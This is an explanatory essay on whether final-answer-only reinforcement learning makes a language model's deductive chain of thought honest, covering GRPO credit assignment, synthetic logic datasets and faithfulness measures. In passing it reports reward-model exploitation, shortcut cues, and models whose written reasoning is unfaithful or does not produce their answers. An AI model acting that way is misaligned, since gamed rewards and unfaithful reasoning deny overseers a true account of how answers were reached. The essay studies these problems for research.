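# Does rewarding only the final answer on deductive reasoning tasks make a language model's written reasoning honest?

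## What outcome-only training is, and what "honest reasoning" can mean

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a question takes several steps, most current models write out some working before the answer. This working is the model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought. People read it to see how the model got to an answer and whether to believe the answer.

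In much of the training behind this behaviour, a program compares the model's final answer with the known correct one and turns the result into a number, the reward. The reward doesn't depend on whether the working made sense. The training then makes high-reward responses more likely.

Deduction is the easiest setting in which to ask whether such training makes the written reasoning honest, because logic determines whether an answer follows from what the question states. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained models either to derive an answer from stated premises or to say that the premises do not determine it. But "honest" covers at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

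### Deduction and entailment

Premises entail a conclusion when no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Deduction is reasoning towards such conclusions from the premises alone, with no outside knowledge. Take these four:

1. If Ana is at work, the office is open.
2. If the lift is running, the office is open.
3. If the office is open, the heating is on.
4. Ana is at work.

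Is the heating on? Premises 4 and 1 give an open office, and premise 3 then gives the heating, so the answer is yes.

The right answer to "Is the lift running?" is "unknown", even though in most real offices it would be. All four premises can be true whether or not the lift is running. Premise 2 allows an inference from the lift to the office, but not from the office to the lift.

One chain of steps is enough to justify "yes". To justify "unknown", a reasoner needs either a pair of situations like the two just described or a search that has covered every route from the premises, since a search that stopped early could have missed a proof.

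### Outcome-only rewards, process rewards and imitation

During reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Each complete response is called a rollout. An outcome-only reward is a number computed from a rollout's final answer alone. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this as a reward of zero at every token except the last, which receives the whole score. A process reward also scores intermediate steps. They assign it at the last token of each step, based on the text up to that point.

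The best-known example of outcome-only training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reward was based on whether the final answer was correct and placed no constraint on the reasoning process. DeepSeek's researchers chose this approach because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They had also seen models exploit flaws in learned reward models during large-scale training, a problem that checking answers with a simple rule avoids. Process rewards, which score individual reasoning steps, are also expensive when no program can check those steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used human annotators to label 1,560 sampled solutions to grade-school maths problems.

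The term "outcome-only" slightly idealises real training runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for putting its reasoning between the required markers, and the reward used by Liu and colleagues includes a term for length. Neither addition depends on whether one reasoning step follows from another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the main alternative to reinforcement learning, trains a model to imitate example responses by raising the average log-probability of their tokens. If the examples contain worked steps, the model learns to reproduce those too, which is why Uesato and colleagues class SFT on full solutions as process-based supervision.

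### How GRPO assigns credit

Like DeepSeek, Liu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to predict the reward a response will earn, then compare the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same question.

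For one question the current model produces a group of G rollouts, and a program gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With a right-or-wrong reward, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it out, r is 1 when the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on groups of 16, and Liu and colleagues sampled groups of five. Here is an invented group of five for the heating question, with two right answers:

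| Rollout | Written reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana is at work, so the office is open. The office is open, so the heating is on. | yes | 1 | +1.22 |
| B | Ana is at work, so the lift is running. The lift is running, so the office is open. The office is open, so the heating is on. | yes | 1 | +1.22 |
| C | Ana is at work, so the office is open. No premise mentions the heating. | unknown | 0 | −0.82 |
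| D | I cannot find a rule that links Ana to the heating. | unknown | 0 | −0.82 |
| E | The lift may not be running, so the heating is off. | no | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 2/5, or 0.4, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6, about 0.49. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = +1.22 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.4)/0.49 = −0.82, so the five advantages sum to zero. (Software that divides by four instead of five when computing the standard deviation gives +1.10 and −0.73.) Rewards of +1 and −1 would produce the same advantages, because the scale cancels.

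If only one of the five had been right, its advantage would have been +2.0. If all five had been right or all five wrong, every rollout's reward would have equaled the average, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

The advantages then enter the objective that training maximises. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, token t of rollout i contributes this term:

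$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\Big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

The objective averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout, then over the G rollouts in the group, and then over the training questions.

The ratio w is a token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. It starts at 1. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a fraction ε in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Most versions, including theirs, add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy.

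The advantage in this formula is indexed by rollout, not by token. *DeepSeekMath* states that under outcome supervision, every token in an output receives the output's normalised reward as its advantage. In a 60-token rollout with a correct final answer, each token's log-probability enters the first update with weight 1.22/(5 × 60), about 0.004, whichever sentence it belongs to. Clipping can later stop individual tokens from contributing to the gradient, but this depends on how far their probabilities have moved, not on whether the reasoning step was sound.

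The first step of rollout B is invalid, because nothing in the premises leads from Ana to the lift. The tokens of that step still get +1.22, the same as the tokens of the sound steps after it. Rollout C opens with a correct inference, but the tokens of that inference get −0.82.

The effect is clearest at the first word where the rollouts differ. After "Ana is at work, so the", A and C continue with "office" and B continues with "lift". If the rollouts are equally long, "office" gets a total of 1.22 − 0.82 = 0.41 (before rounding) and "lift" gets 1.22, so this update pushes the model toward the unsound continuation three times as hard as toward the sound one. One group of five is a tiny sample, and over many groups the push toward each continuation depends on how often it goes with a right answer.

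A process reward can give different steps different advantages. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Suppose rollout B has three steps, the first of them invalid, with normalised rewards of −1.5, +0.5 and +0.5. Tokens in the first step then get an advantage of −0.5, those in the second +1.0 and those in the third +0.5. But an invalid step won't always get a negative advantage. With two more sound steps at +0.5 each, the first step's advantage would be +0.5, and training would reinforce the invalid inference.

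Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also spreads credit evenly over a response. *DeepSeekMath* treats it as an update in which every token has weight 1 and the text comes from a curated dataset instead of the model's own attempts. Whether the steps it teaches are sound depends on whoever wrote the examples.

### Three properties that "honest" can mean

**Honest abstention**, which Liu and colleagues define as honesty, is answering only when the premises entail the answer, and saying so when they do not. They note that honesty usually requires a model both to admit the limits of its own knowledge and to recognise when a question has no answer in the information supplied. Deduction isolates the second requirement. Liu and colleagues label a question 1 if some sequence of inferences leads from the premises to the conclusion, and 0 if none does. To score a response, a program needs the label, the correct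 value where there is one, and the model's final answer.

**Step validity** means that each written step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) distinguishes it from coherence and usefulness. A chain that skips a step may be incoherent to a reader, but its next step can still be valid because it follows from what came before. A valid step may also be useless for reaching the answer. Uesato and colleagues measured a version of step validity as trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which the working contains at least one wrong step. They included only correctly answered problems because checking the final answer already catches the rest.

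**Faithfulness** is whether the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written text, and as unfaithful when it reaches the answer directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for more. The answer should depend on the written steps, and the text should disclose every critical cause of the answer, though it need not record every internal computation.

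The paper's fourth criterion is soundness, meaning that the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning. The paper grants that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then calls all four criteria jointly necessary, which is not quite consistent. It seems right not to require soundness, since a model that makes a bad inference and writes it down accurately has given a faithful account of bad reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), by contrast, calls a thinking process faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and causally tied to the answer. Under that definition, a model could fail because its steps are incorrect or because they are not causally tied to its answer, so it is better to judge the two separately.

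The four premises show that a rollout can have some of these properties and lack others. Rollout B answers "yes", which the premises entail, so it counts as honest abstention. Its first step is invalid, but the rollout may still be faithful if the model actually relied on the imaginary lift to reach its answer.

Rollout A has two valid steps and the right answer. But suppose the model already gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 before writing any reasoning, because nearly every question about heating in its training data had that answer. The reasoning would then be a correct proof that played no part in producing the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses the term "performative" for reasoning that continues long after the model has settled on its answer. Nobody could detect this by reading the text, since another copy of the model might write the same two sentences and depend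 on them. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether a step matters by replacing it with its negation and checking whether the answer changes.

In a middle case, the hidden computation makes the same two inferences as the text but doesn't use the text. The description would then be accurate by coincidence, and it would still fail a definition that requires the answer to depend on the written steps.

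The lift question also illustrates the third case. A model writes "I cannot find a rule that settles this" and answers "unknown". The verdict is correct, so the reward is 1, and the sentence may be a faithful report. But failing to find a derivation does not show that none exists, and the text considers neither of the two situations that would show this. If the verdict counts as a step, that step is invalid. It seems fair to count it, since Liu and colleagues instructed their models, for one of their two tasks, to include a final step that determines whether the question is answerable. Rollout D gives up in almost the same words on the heating question, where giving up is wrong, so a single correct "unknown" does not show whether a model recognised the gap or stopped looking.

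All three responses earn full marks from an outcome-only reward and count as honest under Liu and colleagues' definition. The question about intermediate reasoning therefore concerns step validity and faithfulness. Anyone with the premises and the text can check validity, but testing faithfulness requires access to the model, because someone has to alter or cut the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, describe why reasoning can pass one test and fail the other. A chain can be easy for a third party to check yet have no causal link to the answer, and an answer can depend heavily on steps too vague for anyone to check.

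## Choosing a deductive task and knowing what its scores show

When a model gives the wrong date for a battle, it may have lacked the fact or reasoned badly from facts it had, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues chose deduction because the premises supply every fact the answer depends on, so a missing fact can't explain a wrong answer. They also wanted questions that take many steps, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones, so they wrote programs to generate them. Realistic questions, they argue, mix reasoning with domain knowledge and stylistic cues, and a model's training text may have included similar ones.

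Their programs produce two datasets, GraphLA for linear algebra and GraphLI for logical inference. Both build on a directed acyclic hypergraph. Each hyperedge runs from a set of premises to one conclusion and represents an inference that needs all of those premises. "Acyclic" means that no statement can help to derive itself. The given statements are the roots, and the question asks about a statement at the far end. To make an unanswerable question, a program alters the hypergraph until no sequence of hyperedges leads from the roots to that statement.

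### GraphLA: prices linked by equations

GraphLA follows the design that Ouyang (2025) introduced in *TreeCut*, where every question is about the price of food. Ouyang's smallest example has four statements:

1. A burger costs 14 dollars.
2. Three scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers.
3. Three pies cost 12 dollars less than three burgers.
4. A BLT sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three scrambled eggs.

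The problem is to find the price of the BLT. Two burgers cost 28 dollars, so three scrambled eggs cost 24 dollars, and the BLT costs 24 − 13 = 11 dollars. Statement 3, which fixes the price of a pie at 10 dollars, is a distractor because it is irrelevant to the question.

Deleting statement 2 leaves only one statement about the BLT, that it costs 13 dollars less than three eggs. The BLT could then cost 8 dollars if an egg costs 7, or 11 dollars if an egg costs 8. Both sets of prices fit the remaining statements, so the right answer is "Unknown".

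To generate such a question, a program picks a whole-number price for every dish. It arranges the dishes in a tree and writes one equation of the form am + bn = c for each link, computing c from the prices it has already picked, so the equations cannot conflict. One chain of links leads from the dish with a stated price to the dish in the question. The reasoning depth k is the number of equations on that chain, which is two in the BLT example. Other dishes branch off as distractors. For an unanswerable question, the program deletes one link of the chain, and a setting called the cut depth controls how far that link is from the dish in the question.

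The questions Liu and colleagues used for training are much larger. Each involves 15 dishes, with k between 5 and 14, coefficients from 1 to 10 and prices from 10 to 50 dollars. In the answerable example they print, a crab cake costs 17 dollars and the solver must find the price of a bowl of ramen elsewhere in the tree. Solving nine equations in order gives 40, 39, 36, 44, 38, 18, 48, 50 and finally 10 dollars for the ramen. The other five statements are distractors. The statements don't appear in the order a solver needs them, so finding the next useful equation is part of the task.

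### GraphLI: chained rules of logic

GraphLI uses ten rules of propositional logic. They include modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B), modus tollens (from "if A then B" and not-B, infer not-A) and disjunctive syllogism (from "A or B" and not-A, infer B). The idea came from *Multi-LogiEval* (2024), a benchmark that covers many inference rules in multi-step problems. Some earlier datasets covered only modus ponens or only single steps.

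A program chains two rules when the conclusion of one matches a premise of the other, and it discards chains that contradict themselves. It keeps the premises that a chain needs, along with its final conclusion, and drops everything in between. Then it adds irrelevant rules and replaces the letters with events on a university campus. Here is a cut-down version of an example from the dataset:

1. If Yara stayed up revising, Xander had lunch at the cafeteria.
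2. If Zach cheered at the match, Xander had lunch at the cafeteria.
3. If Xander had lunch at the cafeteria, Brian went to office hours.
4. Yara stayed up revising or Zach cheered at the match.

Statement 4 doesn't specify whether it was Yara or Zach, but Xander had lunch in either case, so statement 3 implies that Brian went to office hours. Inferring that Xander had lunch requires statements 1, 2 and 4 together, which is why the dataset needs hyperedges as well as edges.

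Liu and colleagues turn such a question into one whose answer is "No" in one of three ways:

- **Removing a premise.** Without statement 2, Zach may have cheered while none of the other events happened.
- **Falsifying a premise.** If statement 2 is about William and not Zach, the same situation is possible again. The program can also negate a premise or swap "and" with "or".
- **Falsifying the conclusion.** The premises stay as they are, and the question asks whether Brian did *not* go to office hours.

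They check that the conclusion no longer follows after each change. This matters because the premises may contain a second way to derive it that the change left intact.

### How small models did without training

Liu and colleagues tested three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). For this test they generated smaller questions, 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable at each setting.

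On answerable GraphLA questions, all three models got worse as chains grew longer, and their accuracy was close to zero beyond a depth of six. On unanswerable ones, the 0.6B and 3B models scored low at every depth. The 1.7B model did moderately well on small questions but got worse once the depth passed six and the question involved more than seven dishes. On GraphLI, where guessing gives 50%, the 1.7B and 3B models were near 50% by a depth of eight. Irrelevant rules lowered accuracy less than depth did. The 0.6B model fell below 50%, mostly because it broke the required answer format, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

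The larger questions used for training were harder still. These are the scores with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and no training:

| Model | GraphLA, answerable | GraphLA, unanswerable | GraphLI, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.0% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.7% | 18.9% | 49.3% |

A model can be good at the arithmetic and still miss a missing link. When Ouyang tested larger models in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 84% of answerable problems at the greatest depth but recognised only 39% of unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini solved every answerable problem at every depth, but it still made up a price for 42% of the unanswerable problems at the shallowest depth, where each problem mentions only four dishes. On chains of depth 8, GPT-4o made up a price more than 60% of the time when the missing link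 was near the middle, and less than half the time when it was close to either end.

### What a correct answer is worth as evidence

Liu and colleagues report accuracy overall and separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. None of these scores measures the quality of the reasoning steps. A model can score well for reasons that have little to do with deduction, more easily on some datasets than on others.

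A program that prints "Unknown" for every GraphLA question scores 50%, because half of the questions are unanswerable. That is far higher than any untrained model in the table, and all three models scored exactly 50% after plain GRPO training. An overall score near 50% therefore means little without separate scores for the answerable and unanswerable questions. Even a perfect score on the unanswerable questions means little if the score on the answerable ones is near zero.

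A model may be able to learn when to answer "Unknown" without doing the deduction. A tree of 15 dishes has 14 links, and one further statement gives a price, so an answerable question in the training set has 15 statements. Deleting one to make the question unanswerable leaves 14. The two examples that Liu and colleagues print have exactly these counts. If the rest of the dataset follows the same recipe, a model could learn to tell the two kinds apart by counting sentences. In the printed unanswerable example, the missing statement is the given price, so a reader can see that no sentence says what any dish costs without following the chain. Trained models may not use such cues, but accuracy scores can't rule out that they do.

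Such shortcuts have misled researchers before. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) compared training on logic problems that require many steps with training on problems that require few. The deeper problems seemed to make models reason better in the first version of the experiment, but most of the gain came from negated statements in the questions, which made "contradiction" the more likely label. Once the researchers balanced the negations, fourteen repeated runs of a 0.6B model showed no difference between the two kinds of training in how well the model told entailment from contradiction.

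#### "No" is a verdict

On GraphLA, a model can answer "Unknown" instead of giving a price. GraphLI allows only "Yes" or "No", and "No" means that the conclusion does not follow. A model that can't tell whether it follows still has to pick one.

The label "No" also covers conclusions that the premises leave open and conclusions that they contradict. If statement 2 is missing from the campus example, the premises leave open whether Brian went to office hours, so the label is "No". The label is also "No" if the full premises are given and the question is whether Brian did *not* go, even though the premises show that he did. The dataset's wording adds to the confusion because the question is whether one can draw a conclusion about the truth of the statement. In the second case, a careful reader could answer yes, because the premises show that the statement is false. High accuracy on these questions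 shows that a model can classify conclusions as following or not following, but not that it admits when the premises leave something open.

#### How much guessing can hide

Suppose that a model writes a valid chain of reasoning for a share v of the questions on a balanced yes/no task. Suppose also that valid chains always end in the right answer, and that the model guesses evenly on everything else. Its accuracy a is then

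$$a = v + \frac{1-v}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 2a - 1.$$

One of the trained models reached 86% accuracy on GraphLI, which corresponds to valid chains on only 72% of questions. Out of 100 questions, the model reasons correctly on 72, guesses on the other 28, and gets 14 of those right. About one in six of its correct answers therefore lacks valid reasoning.

Assuming that the model guesses with 50% accuracy overstates the share of valid chains if cues in the questions help it guess. If the model gets a share g of the remaining questions right, then the share of questions with valid chains is v = (a − g)/(1 − g), where a is overall accuracy. With g at 70%, an accuracy of 86% corresponds to valid chains on just 53% of questions. With g at 86%, it corresponds to none. Accuracy therefore sets an upper limit on the share of valid chains (86% here), but no lower limit above zero.

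Guessing succeeds far less often when the answer is a number. GraphLA prices range from 10 to 50 dollars, so a model that knows this and picks at random from the 41 possibilities is right about 2.4% of the time. By the same formula, 86% accuracy on the answerable questions would mean a valid calculation on 85.7% of them. A correct price at the end of nine equations is therefore much stronger evidence of valid reasoning than a correct "Yes", though two errors may still cancel, and the model may do the calculation without relying on the text it writes.

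It isn't conclusive evidence either. In the last equation of the printed example, three pizzas cost 90 dollars more than six bowls of ramen, so a pizza costs 30 dollars more than two bowls. If every dish costs between 10 and 50 dollars, the ramen must cost exactly 10. The prompt doesn't state the price range, but a model could learn it over thousands of training questions and skip the other eight equations. Most equations don't narrow the answer this much. A model can more easily answer "Unknown" without doing the deduction, since it is the same word every time.

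#### How much depth a question requires

A problem's depth label gives the length of one proof, but a shorter proof may exist. Juran and colleagues checked eight datasets for this by counting mandatory steps, the steps that appear in every possible proof under a stated set of rules. Problems labeled depth 5 had 4.7 mandatory steps on average in ProofWriter, a widely used collection of rule-based questions, and about two in FLD×2, a corpus built for training models in formal logic. A third dataset, ProverQA, includes a written reasoning chain for each problem. In 54% of its hard problems, the conclusion follows from fewer premises than the chain cites.

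GraphLA does well on this measure. Its dishes form a tree, so only one path connects the given price to the question, and deleting any link on that path leaves the answer open (apart from lucky cases like the ramen). GraphLI does worse, as the full version of the campus example shows. It has 18 statements and asks whether Quinn practised for a play *or* Rachel joined a tutorial. Seven of the statements are enough to establish that Rachel did. Another set of nine, which shares three statements with the first, establishes that Quinn did. Either set justifies "Yes", so a model can skip the longer derivation and still reach the right answer by valid reasoning. A correct answer to a question marked "depth 15" therefore doesn't show that the model can carry out 15 steps.

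### Evidence for "not derivable"

A proof is enough to support a "Yes", but a "No" needs evidence that covers every possible line of reasoning from the premises, as in the lift question.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work with questions for which such evidence is easy to write down. They use Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules, and require a certificate with the answer, meaning evidence that a program can check. Their illustration is a pair of questions that differ in one atom (an atom here is a basic statement such as p3):

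| | Derivable | Not derivable |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | p1, p2 | p1, p2 |
| Rule 1 | p3 if p1 and p2 | p3 if p1 and p2 |
| Rule 2 | p4 if **p3** | p4 if **p6** |
| Rule 3 | p5 if p6 | p5 if p6 |
| Goal | p4 | p4 |
| Certificate | Proof: p1 and p2 are facts, rule 1 gives p3, rule 2 gives p4 | Closure: p1, p2, p3 |

The closure is a list of everything that can be derived from the facts and rules. A program checks the closure on the right by going through the rules. Rule 1 applies because p1 and p2 are on the list, but its result, p3, is already there. Rules 2 and 3 don't apply because they need p6, which is missing. No rule can add anything new. Any proof must start from the facts and use these rules, so it can only derive what is on the list. Since p4 is not on the list, it cannot be proved.

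A model that stops searching too early will fail this check. Suppose it answers "not derivable" to the question on the left and gives p1, p2 and p3 as its closure. Rule 2 applies to p3 and yields p4, which is missing from the list, so the checker rejects the list. If the model had written only "I cannot find a rule that settles this", the checker could not have detected that the search was incomplete.

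The two questions in each pair match in facts, number of rules and length, which removes the kind of counting cue that GraphLA may contain. Requiring a certificate also shows how often a correct verdict comes with faulty evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov first fine-tuned 3B Qwen models on such pairs. When these models correctly answered "not derivable", the checker accepted their closures 77% of the time on the shallower of two tasks and 66% on the deeper one. A score based only on verdicts would have counted the remaining answers as correct.

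A closure suits Datalog because its rules contain no "or". GraphLI premises often contain one, and a list of individually derivable events would miss conclusions that require reasoning by cases, as with Yara and Zach. The natural certificate for such questions is a countermodel, a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In the campus example without statement 2, one countermodel is the situation where Zach cheered and nothing else happened, and checking it takes one pass through the premises. Juran and colleagues attach countermodels to every problem they label as neither entailed nor contradicted, and their checker evaluates them directly. For an unanswerable GraphLA question, the certificate could be two price lists that fit every statement but disagree on the dish in question. A Datalog closure is also a countermodel if the listed atoms are treated as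 true and all others as false.

Large models also reach correct negative verdicts for bad reasons. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave eight models programs in Prolog, a logic programming language related to Datalog. They made a query unprovable by altering a single fact that its proof needs, so a correct explanation has to name that fact. At the greatest depth, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, and 34 of its explanations named the missing fact. Another 21 named facts that the program does support, 15 were vague or incomplete, and in the other 14 cases it gave no reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 11% of 91 correct verdicts named the right fact. A language model classified the explanations, and humans checked a tenth of the problems. The GPT-5.5 figures come from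 summaries that OpenAI provides in place of the full reasoning, and a summary may omit a fact that the full reasoning included. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lower share doesn't have this problem, because its full reasoning is open.

### Larger models and ordinary language

Liu and colleagues expect their main trends to hold beyond the three small models they tested, but larger models' results on other synthetic tasks are mixed. Juran and colleagues wrote logic problems in plain English in which every planned step is mandatory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all of the problems with 13 or more mandatory steps and Google's Gemma-4-31B solved 95%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved at most 13%. So the collapse of small Qwen models beyond six or eight steps is not a general limit on language models.

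Longer problems are still hard for language models. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight models and found that most were near chance beyond depth 10. The best, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% at depth 20. Their deepest programs contain about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, so deeper problems also have more text. To separate the two effects, they tested four open models on texts of about 2,600 tokens and varied only the depth of the query. Average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. The same models scored 99% at depth 0 when the prompt was very short, so both longer text and more steps reduce accuracy. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also reports that six large models declined with depth on another synthetic task. A 4B model trained on that task by reinforcement learning still got 40% at depth 28, and only one of the six matched it. The paper describes the gain as specific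 to the kind of problem the model had trained on.

These larger models also tend to make a different kind of error. GPT-4o and o3-mini invented prices that the premises didn't support. The models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested answered "unprovable" more often as problems grew, and in Juran and colleagues' tests the typical error was to report a missing premise that was in the text. The tasks differ, so this may not be a change over time. But a bias towards calling questions unanswerable raises a model's score on unanswerable questions and lowers it on answerable ones, so the model's abstentions deserve less credit than their accuracy suggests.

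Wording can make a problem harder without changing its logical structure. FLD×2 often expresses general rules with "something" where "everything" would be clearer. When Juran and colleagues changed only that word in 161 problems, accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though both estimates are uncertain and the true effects could be close to zero. Wording had a much larger effect in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, where a version with the same structure but unfamiliar names cut older models' accuracy from as much as 62.6% to under 5%.

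Synthetic tasks also avoid the problem of deciding what the premises are. Liu and colleagues can label every question by program because only the information in the prompt counts. In contrast, someone who asks whether the lift in a real office is running usually expects the listener to use background knowledge about offices, and "probably" may be the most honest reply. A person has to judge which background knowledge is legitimate before anyone can say whether a model should have abstained from answering such a question.

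## Working out what a final-answer reward favours

The strongest argument for outcome-only rewards is that accidents like the one in the heating example average out over many groups. If sound reasoning gets the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning, even though nobody checks the steps.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They published a revised version under the same title (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The "verifiable rewards" in the title are outcome-only rewards, and a "base LLM" is a model that has only learned to predict text.

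### The theorem and its assumptions

For a given question, let p be the probability that the model writes a valid chain of reasoning, α the probability that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an invalid chain does. Wen and colleagues use a stricter standard than step validity. They require a correct chain to be complete as well as accurate, so a chain of true steps with a gap in it counts as invalid.

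The theorem has four assumptions:

- α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this the logic prior, because they expect pre-training on large amounts of text to have produced it.
- The rewards in a group are not all equal.
- The group is large enough that its mean and standard deviation are close to their expected values.
- Each update is a plain gradient step, without clipping or a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

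The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation σ is the square root of μ(1 − μ). A valid chain earns α on average, so its expected advantage is (α − μ)/σ, and an invalid chain's is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{valid}]=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{invalid}]=\frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

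The expected advantage is positive for valid chains and negative for invalid ones whenever α exceeds β. Suppose that 20% of chains are valid, that valid chains are right 90% of the time and that invalid ones are right 30% of the time. Then μ is 0.42, σ is 0.49, and the expected advantages are +0.97 for valid chains and −0.24 for invalid ones. The update therefore raises p, the share of valid chains, and the next update raises it again.

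Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same formula for training with a checker that makes mistakes. They define J as the rate at which the checker accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones, and they show that the difference in expected advantage between good and bad responses is J/σ. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. The final answer is then an unreliable checker of the reasoning, so the two problems are the same and J equals α − β.

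Rad and colleagues' model predicts that bad responses die out when J is positive and take over when J is negative, and that the language model drifts when J is zero. They saw the same reversal when they corrupted the rewards of a 3B Qwen model learning to write Python. Their model also predicts that a small positive J slows learning without changing the end result.

That last prediction requires J to stay positive throughout training. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen as α rises and β falls, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It describes one update on one question, and they say it guarantees nothing about new questions. They also accept that α might not exceed β when pre-training has left a model with a false belief that happens to produce right answers. In that case GRPO would reinforce the false belief.

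### Evidence from competition mathematics

Earlier researchers had found that reinforcement learning raises a model's score on a single attempt but not always its Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is right. With enough attempts, the base model does as well as the trained one. Some concluded that training only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

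Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's successes are lucky. Their main tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, are American mathematics competitions in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In one of their examples, a base model gives the right answer without solving the problem. The problem is about a point inside a tetrahedron that is equally far from every face. Qwen2.5-32B wrote an incorrect volume formula and a matrix with wrong entries, and never worked out a value from either. It then stated that "after calculating the values" the answer was 104, which is correct. The model may have memorised or guessed the answer, but the written calculation did not produce it.

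They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the chain is correct. For a question with G sampled responses, D of which meet both conditions, it is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

The fraction is the probability that K responses drawn from the G include none of the D good ones.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with a GRPO-style method called DAPO on about 17,000 maths problems. On ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model and then overtook it as K grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on both AIME tests at every K up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

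The other results are weaker. On two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could already solve the problems given enough attempts, so training made less difference. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Further reinforcement learning on maths also produced no distinct gap at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K, for a 7B model that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions.

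Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and had the chains judged at several stages. The share of right answers with correct chains rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. But after 400 steps, the model gave the right answer almost every time on most of the training questions it had mastered, while the median share of its right answers with correct chains was only about 0.7.

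This plateau casts doubt on the assumption that β falls. Suppose the model gets a question right 99% of the time, and 30% of those right answers come from flawed chains. Even if every wrong answer also came from a flawed chain, flawed chains would still be right about 97% of the time, so β has risen close to 1 on such questions. In groups of 16 answers, the size used in DAPO training, all 16 would be right 85% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Wen and colleagues conclude that a reward based only on answers may give no chance to correct the remaining flaws.

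### How far to trust the judge

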